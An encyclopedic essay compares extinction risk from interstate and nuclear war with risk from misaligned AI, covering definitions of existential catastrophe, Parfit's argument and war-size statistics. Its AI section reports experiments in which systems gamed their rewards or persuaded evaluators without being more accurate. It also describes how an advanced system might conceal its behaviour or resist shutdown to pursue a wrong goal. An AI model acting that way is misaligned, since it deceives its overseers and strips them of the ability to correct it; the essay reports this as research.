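# Destruction by war between states and destruction by misaligned AI: how scholars compare the two risks

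## The two dangers and how each would kill

War between states and misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) are two ways in which humans might destroy themselves. An interstate war is organised armed conflict between the forces of two or more states, with or without nuclear weapons. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its designers and users did not intend. Scholars of catastrophic risk often mention the two together, and some think either could kill a large part of humanity. The two dangers would kill by different means, and the evidence about them is of different kinds.

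### War, conventional and nuclear

Many scholars who count wars use the definition from Correlates of War, a research project whose records begin in 1816. The project's *Typology of war* defines war as sustained combat with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. For wars between states, its *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) adds that these deaths must occur within twelve months and that both sides must have armed forces capable of "effective resistance". Melvin Small and J. David Singer set the resistance condition to keep massacres and other one-sided killing out of the record.

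This rule counts soldiers who die in combat but not civilians who starve afterwards, so a border war and a nuclear war can fall into the same class, although the nuclear war might kill many thousands of times as many people. An AI takeover that humans had no means of fighting would not count as a war under this rule, and would be closer to what Small and Singer excluded.

Conventional weapons, such as shells, bombs and missiles filled with chemical explosive, kill by blast, flying fragments and fire close to where they land. To kill on a large scale, an army has to deliver many of them over months or years, usually while the enemy shoots back. Conventional wars have still killed tens of millions of people, many of them through hunger and disease.

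A nuclear weapon can wreck a city in a single detonation. It gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, such as those of uranium or plutonium (fission), or from using a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei (fusion), which releases far more. Engineers measure that energy in kilotons and megatons, equivalent to thousands and millions of tons of TNT. According to *World nuclear forces* (2026), a yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and armed forces had deployed about 4,012. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

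If states used these weapons on one another, people would die by several routes, and the routes reach very different distances.

The blast and heat of a nuclear detonation act within seconds, in and around the target. About half of the energy goes into blast and shock, 35% into heat and 15% into radiation, according to Briefly's *The Real Impact of a Nuclear Bomb*, a digest of a press commentary. The blast wave collapses buildings on the people inside. The heat burns skin and starts fires, which can merge into a single fire that kills people who survived the blast. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the United States bombed in 1945, are the only cities that have been attacked with nuclear weapons. Historians still dispute how many people died immediately. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, gives a range of 100,000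 to 200,000 for the two cities together, with more deaths from radiation later.

Fallout is radioactive debris that falls back to earth. A detonation near the ground sucks up soil and rubble, which mix with radioactive material from the bomb and settle over hours and days, sometimes far downwind. High doses kill within weeks, and lower doses raise the rate of cancer and other diseases for decades, as doctors found among the survivors in Japan. Fallout from tests alone caused enough concern that the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere.

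The loss of infrastructure kills more slowly. People who escaped the bombs still need clean water, medicine and heating, and a city without power or working hospitals cannot provide these for long. Farms hundreds of miles from any target need diesel and fertiliser, which may no longer arrive.

Cooling and famine from a nuclear war could reach people in countries that took no part in it. In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists proposed the idea of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the globe. The heat of the fires carries the soot upwards, and some of it reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. There it can spread around the world and block sunlight for years. Crops fail as temperatures fall and rainfall changes. Estimates of the resulting famine vary widely and depend mainly on the amount of soot.

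Scientists understand the bombs' effects on a city much better than anything further along this chain. The National Academies divide the path from the use of weapons to the effects on society into six stages and warn that uncertainty grows along it, however well scientists understand any one stage. Nobody has observed a nuclear war between two armed opponents, so researchers rely on wildfires, volcanic eruptions and past famines as imperfect stand-ins. The National Academies' committee ran no new models and left out the direct effects of radiation and fallout. Its study summarizes what scientists know about the environmental effects and does not estimate total deaths.

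### Misaligned AI, loss of control and takeover

The AI systems at issue are general-purpose, able to do many kinds of task, from writing text to writing software. Many now work as agents that use tools, act on the internet and hand tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Writers who fear a catastrophe mostly worry about more capable successors. Some write about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and some about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them.

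The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science with input from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It calls a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. Misalignment is possible because developers train a system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They adjust billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, and they cannot fully predict what behaviour will result.

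Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. Going to that spot had earned exactly the same rewards in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, researchers rewarded AI systems for answers that human evaluators judged correct. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators, but their answers were not correct more often.

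A misaligned system need not be hostile to anyone. "Goal" here means a pattern in what a system does and does not imply that the system feels or wants anything. The worry is that an advanced system with the wrong goal might treat human interference as an obstacle. If its operators could stop it from reaching that goal by switching it off, then concealing its behaviour or resisting shutdown would serve the goal. Whether there is good reason to expect such systems is much disputed.

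Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that shape their future. Official definitions differ in how much they require. For Bengio and colleagues, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If, for one afternoon, a developer could not reliably shut down a single model, that might meet the European definition but would fall far short of the other. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already occurred may be using different definitions.

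People can also lose control of AI without the AI resisting them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Active loss of control does not always require misalignment, since a person could build or instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI ought to be free of human control.

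An AI takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. According to Bengio and colleagues, an active loss of control requires three conditions to hold at once. The systems must have the necessary capabilities, such as long-term planning, deception and the ability to keep running when people try to stop them. They must also tend to use those capabilities against human control. And people must have deployed them where they have, or can get, the access to do harm, for instance in power grids, financial systems or cloud computing.

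Experts disagree about whether this will ever happen. Some of those whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider human extinction a plausible result. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues themselves judged in February 2026 that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, found "weak plausibility" and recommended continued monitoring. That finding describes the state of the evidence and does not imply a low probability, still less a high one.

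The account of how people would die has little detail. AI systems with decisive power might use weapons that humans have already built, or new ones such as engineered pathogens. They might divert land, energy and food to some other purpose and leave people without them. Or they might rule without killing anyone. This would be disempowerment, the lasting loss of human power over humanity's future, which can occur whether or not people die.

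### The two side by side

| | Interstate war, at its worst nuclear | Takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what kills | Armed forces under the orders of governments; after a nuclear war, also radiation, cold and hunger | AI systems, with whatever weapons, machines or human helpers they can command |
| What it aims at | Victory, survival or better terms against a particular enemy | Whatever goal training happened to produce; human deaths could be a means or a side effect |
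| What ends it | A ceasefire, surrender or exhaustion; the cooling ends years later, as the soot falls out | Humans regain control, if they can; otherwise there is no agreed stopping point |
| Has it happened before? | Interstate wars, many times; nuclear attack on cities, twice, in 1945; nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, never | Never |
| Kind of evidence | Records of wars, two bombed cities, weapons tests, climate and crop models, past eruptions, wildfires and famines | Theoretical arguments, laboratory tests, incidents with present systems, forecasts |

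The last two rows partly support the view that nuclear war is the real danger and AI takeover a speculative one. Nuclear weapons exist, thousands of them are ready for use, and the first steps from detonation to death are documented. But the cooling and famine that bear on humanity's survival have no precedent either, and the evidence for them comes from models and analogies. The means of killing in a nuclear war are known, but how far they would reach is uncertain. AI takeover involves decisive power over humanity by definition, so the open questions are whether any system could get that power and what would happen to the people under it.

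### The 2023 statement

The best-known pairing of the two dangers is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Alan Robock, a climate scientist known for his work on nuclear winter, and Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament affairs at the United Nations, also signed.

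The sentence asserts that the two dangers share a priority. It gives no probability for either, so it cannot mean that they are equally likely. It also does not suggest that AI would kill the way nuclear weapons do, or that the outcome would be the same, since it uses the word "extinction" only for AI.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which went further than the statement its signatories had signed. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* also did this. In the body of the release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, made a more modest comparison. He said that states had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort.

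Critics objected to the analogy itself. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), called it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warned of the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. Its title compares AI to nuclear winter instead. The objection weakens the headlines more than the statement, because two dangers can deserve the same priority without resembling each other.

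### What a comparison has to settle

Which danger is worse depends on how likely each is, how many people it would kill, whether it would eventually kill everyone, and whether any survivors could regain what they had lost.

Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a useful way to keep the first three apart. They ask of any extinction risk how it starts to cause damage, how it reaches the scale of a global catastrophe, and how it reaches everyone. Each step can fail to happen, so the chance of extinction is a product:

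P(extinction) = P(start) × P(global catastrophe, given a start) × P(everyone dies, given a global catastrophe)

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about which danger is greater, if one means mass death and the other means extinction. In an invented example, danger A has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and one in a hundred such catastrophes kills everyone. Danger B has only a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, but half of those kill everyone. A is then five times as likely as B to cause a global catastrophe, while B is ten times as likely as A to cause extinction, at 1% against 0.1%.

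An estimate of risk based on the number of deaths does not capture whether humanity could recover. A nuclear war might kill billions and leave survivors whose descendants rebuild, while an AI takeover might kill few people or none and permanently leave humanity without a say in its own future.

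## What counts as the destruction of humanity

Some writers on catastrophic risk use "destruction" for anything from ten million deaths to the death of everyone. Others use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential.

### Thresholds based on deaths

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) set the lowest of the well-known thresholds in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book of essays on nuclear war, AI and other dangers. According to Seth Baum's 2009 review of the book, they count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

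A joint report by the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, and the Global Priorities Project uses a much higher threshold. In an article about the report, the Huffington Post described global catastrophic risks as events that might kill a tenth of the world's population. That is now over 800 million people, about eighty times the threshold of 10 million deaths. Very few events in recorded history qualify. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed about one in six people, while the influenza of 1918 killed up to one in twenty. Each world war killed more than 10 million people, but far less than a tenth of humanity.

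The foundation has also described such risks without giving a number. According to a summary by DKKV, a German disaster-prevention organisation, the foundation's 2026 report covers events that could severely affect large numbers of people across several continents or threaten the foundations of civilisation. A takeover that killed nobody might well fit that description.

Forecasters need thresholds that someone could check afterwards. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. The five-year limit excludes a decline over decades, even one that eventually killed more people than a war.

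### Definitions based on the future

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom excluded a conventional world war and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan from this category because humanity could eventually recover from either. He included an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia because nobody could be sure it wouldn't kill everyone, and because any survivors might never rebuild.

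*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the threshold needlessly high and puts the worst violence in history in a lesser class. Bostrom had anticipated a similar objection, writing that calling a risk "endurable" does not make it acceptable or minor, and that a conventional world war would be extremely horrible. The objection still has some force, because people who rank dangers by this scheme may neglect those in the lower class.

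Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refined the definition. Extinction now had to be "premature", so that humanity could flourish for billions of years and then die out without suffering an existential catastrophe. The potential at stake was now potential for "desirable" development. He also divided existential risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

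- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in *The Precipice* (2020): "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Greaves 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*). *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) lists the three forms it can take as extinction, unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia. When people call nuclear war an existential risk, they mostly mean unrecovered collapse, whereas with AI they usually mean extinction or permanent dystopia.

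### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for why permanence matters so much comes from a 1984 passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

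His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history took a single day, everything so far would have taken less than a second. After a war that killed 99% of people, the survivors and their descendants could still live through the rest of that history. Bostrom estimated that at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years. That is more than a million times the number of people alive now.

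This argument assumes that the survivors recover. At today's population, a war that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million. If they and their descendants never rebuilt civilisation, most of the future Parfit cared about would still be lost, and by his reasoning the war would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone.

A more contested premise is that people who may never exist should count. The total view in population ethics counts them, because it ranks outcomes by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Others hold a person-affecting view, roughly that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On that view, it is hard to say who is worse off if future generations are never born. Someone who counted only the deaths of people already alive would reverse Parfit's ranking, because the step from peace to 99% dead involves ninety-nine times as many deaths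 as the step from there to extinction. Greaves says only that it is less clear what person-affecting views imply about extinction.

Scholars also reject the weight on future people in other ways. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. James Lenman, in Bostrom's summary, thinks it largely doesn't matter when humankind goes extinct, as long as it is not too soon. Greaves notes that views that put relieving suffering far above creating happiness are also less likely to treat extinction as bad. Some writers think early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.

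Defenders of Parfit's ranking reply that it does not depend on the total view. Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, rejects adding up well-being and appeals instead to loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, while a war with survivors might not. Bostrom adds that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them.

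These are good reasons to think extinction especially bad, but they do not establish how much worse it is than the death of billions. Cremer and Kemp press this point, arguing that many moral theories support concern about extinction but few support the belief that the far future outweighs the present. Parfit's "very much greater" claim depends on that belief or something close to it.

The disagreement is one reason people who agree on every probability may still rank nuclear war and AI differently. Those who side with Parfit give far more weight to the chance that nobody survives.

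### Whether an AI could be humanity's successor

Bostrom's definition becomes problematic when an AI causes human extinction. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligence would meet that description, so if one killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy, humanity in his sense would have survived. The event could still be an existential catastrophe, but only under the clause about lost potential, and only if the AI created little of value in the future.

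Bostrom's own classifications are not quite consistent on this point. In 2002 he imagined a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. He listed this as a "bang", his term for a sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, although the calculator would survive and presumably still be intelligent. In 2013 he discussed machines without consciousness that replace biological intelligence, and classed that as a "flawed realization".

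He chose the broad wording because the boundary of a biological species does not obviously match anything that people have reason to value. If our descendants changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that need not be a loss, and it might be a great improvement. Greaves applies the same reasoning to replacement. She writes that another kind of being, possibly AI, could displace *Homo sapiens* without catastrophe "from the impartial point of view" if it had the properties that make humans matter morally. She takes these to be intelligence and sentience, the capacity to have experiences that go well or badly. She therefore thinks an extinction event is best defined as the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. Under this definition, if a non-sentient AI killed everyone, that would immediately count as extinction.

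Much depends on whether the AI would be conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. Bostrom describes a future without consciousness as wealthy and capable but, in a relevant sense, uninhabited. Conscious machines might not be enough to avoid a catastrophe, since the future could still contain far less consciousness or happiness than it might have. Greaves adds that an AI that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives, in which case the outcome need not be a catastrophe by her impartial standard.

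Others reject the impartial standard itself. Adams values continuity between the human past and the human future. By that standard, an AI that had killed everyone would seem a poor successor to humanity, however happy it was. Cremer and Kemp object that the fate of enhanced posthumans is a different subject from human extinction, and that scholars who study *Homo sapiens* have the advantage that they can ask existing people what kind of future they want.

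The case for AI successors is weakest when the AI is misaligned. Bostrom's example of a welcome change is one that humans make to themselves. A misaligned AI would fill the future with worthwhile lives only by luck. Even then, killing 8 billion people would still be an enormous wrong by almost any moral standard, and any value in what came afterwards could at most be weighed against it.

Extinction in a nuclear war would leave no AI successor. Bostrom allows that another intelligent species might evolve in the billion years available, but he thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the great apes died too. So someone who places real hope in AI successors should regard extinction by nuclear war as worse than extinction by misaligned AI.

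### Five outcomes

The table applies these definitions to five hypothetical outcomes. In each, the population starts at a little over 8 billion and any deaths occur within five years.

| Outcome | 10 million dead or $10 trillion in damage | More than 10% of humanity dead | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom 2013; Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional world war, 100 million dead | Yes | No, about 1% | No | No |
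| Nuclear war, 5 billion dead, later recovery | Yes | Yes, about 60% | No | No |
| Nuclear war, 5 billion dead, no recovery | Yes | Yes, about 60% | No | Yes, as unrecoverable collapse |
| AI takeover, humans alive but permanently powerless | Only if the damage is large enough | No | No | Yes, unless the AI's future has great value |
| AI takeover, everyone dead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the AI's future has great value |

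Greaves points out that Ord also uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Earth-originating intelligent life, so the final column has the same condition for both takeovers. Someone who defined existential catastrophe only by the fate of *Homo sapiens* could drop the condition.

Many people will find it hard to accept that, under this definition, a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people is not an existential catastrophe if civilisation later recovers, while a takeover that kills no one is (second and fourth rows). The definition does not imply that the takeover would be worse for people alive at the time. Bostrom ranks disasters by their effects on all later generations, and on that scale he treats even the worst disasters of the twentieth century as small.

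Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists repeatedly misreport this as the chance of extinction. Existential catastrophe also includes outcomes that people survive. In the case of nuclear war, these are largely outcomes in which civilization collapses and never recovers, while in the case of AI they are largely ones in which people live on but hold no power.

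### Judging a catastrophe before the end is known

The two nuclear wars in the table would look the same on the day after the bombing, when nobody could know yet whether the survivors would rebuild. Greaves asks whether an event should count as an existential catastrophe based on how things turn out or on what one could expect when it happened.

If the outcome decides, some odd events qualify. Suppose that someone helps a stranger across a road, and through a long chain of accidents this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. By its results, crossing the road was an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't think this fatal, but she prefers a definition in terms of expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and then added up. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

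E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, though she would also accept 50%. The event must reduce the future's value by a large fraction of the amount that immediate extinction would.

Greaves interprets "if C" by asking how things would go if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever it could not have caused, rather than what someone should conclude on learning that it had occurred. She imagines a dictatorship that has used powerful AI to make its rule permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they learn that its rule is permanent, they expect a much worse future, but their discovery should not count as another catastrophe because it only reveals one that has already happened.

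Some invented numbers show the effect on nuclear war. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 without a war and 0 after extinction. Assume that a recovered civilisation would be worth 100 again, and that one which never recovered would be worth almost nothing. If the survivors have an 80% chance of recovery, the war lowers the expected value by 20 and is not an existential catastrophe, even if they never rebuild. If the chance is 30%, the war lowers the expected value by 70. It is then an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, though not if α is 90%, and it remains one even if the survivors do rebuild. Greaves would describe that recovery as an "existential eucatastrophe" following the catastrophe, meaning an event that raises the expected value of the future about as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it.

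She reaches much the same conclusion from Ord's word "potential", which she argues must mean expected value, with each future weighted by its probability, because the other definitions fail. Potential can't be the best future still possible, since hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. A global dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow would leave the best possible future as good as before, though it is the kind of event the concept was meant to cover. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity always acted for the best doesn't work either, because in many of the feared scenarios people don't act that way.

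A takeover would therefore not need to be strictly irreversible. If humans kept a 1% chance of regaining control, almost all of the loss would remain.

### Whose values "potential" contains

Calculating expected value still requires deciding what is valuable. Cremer and Kemp think the field has decided this without saying so. They describe its dominant outlook as a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, the view that there is value in going beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the greatest sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that the far future should take priority in some present choices. Few people hold all three views. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

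Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's typology counts this as permanent stagnation and so puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year, which most people would surely reject. The example is a weaker objection to Ord's definition, because he leaves "potential" open and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell which dangers threaten humanity's potential without already having some idea of what that potential is.

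Harsher criticism comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, who argues that fulfilling humanity's potential in this literature means becoming posthuman and colonising space, and that people who believe so much is at stake could excuse terrible harm to the living. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* criticises the vocabulary from within longtermism, arguing that it has turned early rules of thumb into fixed assumptions.

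Bostrom openly acknowledges that the concept of existential catastrophe involves values. In 2013 he wrote that it is partly evaluative, as "democracy" is, and that people can agree about easy cases while disagreeing about hard ones. Almost everyone would reject a future in which a few people survive in misery on a ruined planet. He treats the priority of preventing existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb, and warns that people could use speculative fears to justify aggression or the loss of civil liberties. His openness answers the charge of concealment, at least in his case, but his typology still seems to get an easy case wrong, the billion years of contented stagnation.

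Cremer and Kemp would rather have scientists study what makes global catastrophes and human extinction more likely, while philosophers separately debate how bad extinction would be and which societies are worth having. They concede that these questions would overlap and that some futures, such as a nuclear winter, would appeal to almost no one.

The division works fairly well for nuclear war, because researchers can describe deaths, famine and even a failure to rebuild without first settling what a good future is. An AI takeover that leaves humans alive is harder to classify. Bostrom says that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, but that identifying a flawed realization requires a value judgement, and he would place most such takeovers in that last category. A study limited to deaths and extinction would miss them. Greaves thinks that focus is too narrow, and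 notes that even people who do not regard extinction as very bad are likely to regard some permanent loss of freedom, such as a totalitarian takeover, as a catastrophe.

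## What the record of past wars and nuclear near misses shows

Scholars have a record of past wars to study, but no record of AI takeovers. States have fought enough wars since the early nineteenth century for statisticians to study how often large wars occur and how large they get. Nuclear war is much harder to study this way because the record consists of two attacks, three days apart in 1945, and some later occasions when people came close to launching more.

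### How much of humanity the largest wars killed

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. It counts civilians as well as soldiers, and includes civil wars and the mass killings of the bloodiest dictatorships. The table shows four of these conflicts, with shares calculated from the paper's figures.

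| Conflict | Deaths: middle estimate (range) | World population at the time | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms wars, China, third century | 38 million (36–40 million) | 202 million | 19% |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million (8–36 million) | 240 million | 5% |
| First World War | 15 million (15–18 million) | 1.78 billion | 0.9% |
| Second World War | 73 million (48–85 million) | 2.31 billion | 3.2% |

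The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, which would be about 260 million people today. Cirillo and Taleb found no conflict that killed more than 19% of humanity.

Death tolls for older wars are much less certain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion rest partly on tax censuses, and some of the apparent fall in population may only reflect a drop in the number of tax collectors at work afterwards. The true toll could be a tenth of the estimate.

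Even the world wars did not shrink the human population. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo estimates that 17.8 million combatants, or 0.78% of humanity, died in the Second World War. The world population grew by nearly 5% between 1939 and 1945.

### Richardson's law

The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson pioneered the statistics of war. He studied the wars of 1820 to 1945 and concluded that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant.

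Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars that Correlates of War lists between 1823 and 2003. He gives the details again in a book chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars looked random. The power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α at 1.53, give or take 0.07. For a war in that group,

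P(at least x battle deaths) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

The exponent is α − 1 because the formula adds up the probabilities of all sizes from x upwards. Under this formula, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants had died out. When α is below 2, the average also never settles, because a new giant eventually raises it.

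### Whether the long peace is a real change

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after 1945 the "long peace", when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided the all-out war that many expected. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds, including war, had declined. The heavy tail in the distribution of war sizes makes a decline in war hard to establish, because long periods without a major war can occur even when the underlying risk hasn't changed.

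Clauset tested this by simulation. He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, enough to put it in the top quarter. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many histories, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars but drawing each war's size at random from the actual list of sizes, so that there was no built-in trend in war size. In 62% of these histories, he found a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. In 11%, he found a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars.

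If the process that produces wars has not changed, any century has a 43% chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before these statistics alone could show that it was more than luck.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a similar conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he used two centuries of Correlates of War data and found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are, apart from fewer new conflicts after the Cold War. He estimated that if states keep fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13% chance that one of them will kill more than 1% of humanity in battle within the next hundred years. He argues that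 a small war can become enormous because leaders dislike losing and each decision to keep fighting can look reasonable at the time.

Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in a much longer record. They could not reject a constant rate for the 504 conflicts in their data since 1500. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied by more than a century, so several decades without one is weak evidence that such conflicts have become less frequent.

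War may still have changed despite these results. Clauset acknowledges that a test with so few large wars would miss all but a dramatic change, and other statisticians have found signs of a change. Nils Lid Hjort of the University of Oslo searched Clauset's 51 wars for the date at which the sizes before and after differed most, and found February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. The exponent α was 1.45 for the 37 earlier wars and 1.93 for the 14 later ones, which would make giant wars much rarer now. Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this large less than 1% of the time. That overstates the evidence, because he chose the date where the difference was largest. A more cautious version of his test gave a p-value of 0.06.

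The strongest evidence of a decline comes from *After the Hemoclysm*, in which Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel analysed 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 using a newer database, Project Mars. They found that wars began far less often after 1950, and the result held when they looked only at wars above the median size. They link the timing to the Korean War, when each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed, with terrible loss of life. In their account, American and Soviet leaders learned from this to limit their rivalry.

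Spagat and colleagues also think Correlates of War hides the decline. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, its list of interstate wars counts a participant as a state only if Britain or France recognised it. The list therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the colonial century look more peaceful than it was. This is a serious flaw in the data that Clauset, Braumoeller and Hjort all used.

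Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Humanity has grown about eightfold since 1800, so battle deaths per head of world population have fallen even if wars are as large as ever. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which covers 1816 to 2007, concludes that wars have not become more severe despite this growth. Clauset prefers absolute numbers, because dividing by world population assumes that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. The share of world population killed is the better measure for an individual's risk of dying in a war and for extinction, which means a share of 100%.

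The case that there have been fewer conventional wars since 1950 seems fairly good. It is much less clear whether the chance that a given war becomes enormous has also fallen. Pinker himself accepted that the distribution of war sizes has a heavy tail, and wrote that a war with a billion deaths was extremely unlikely but not astronomically so.

### Extending the curve to 8 billion deaths

It is tempting to follow Clauset's curve all the way to the end of humanity. With x at 8 billion,

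(8,000,000,000 / 7,061)^(−0.53) ≈ 1 / 1,600

A war that has already passed about 7,000 battle deaths would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of reaching 8 billion. At the historical rate, about 28 wars of that size would occur in a century, so the chance of at least one extinction-level war would be about 1.7% per century.

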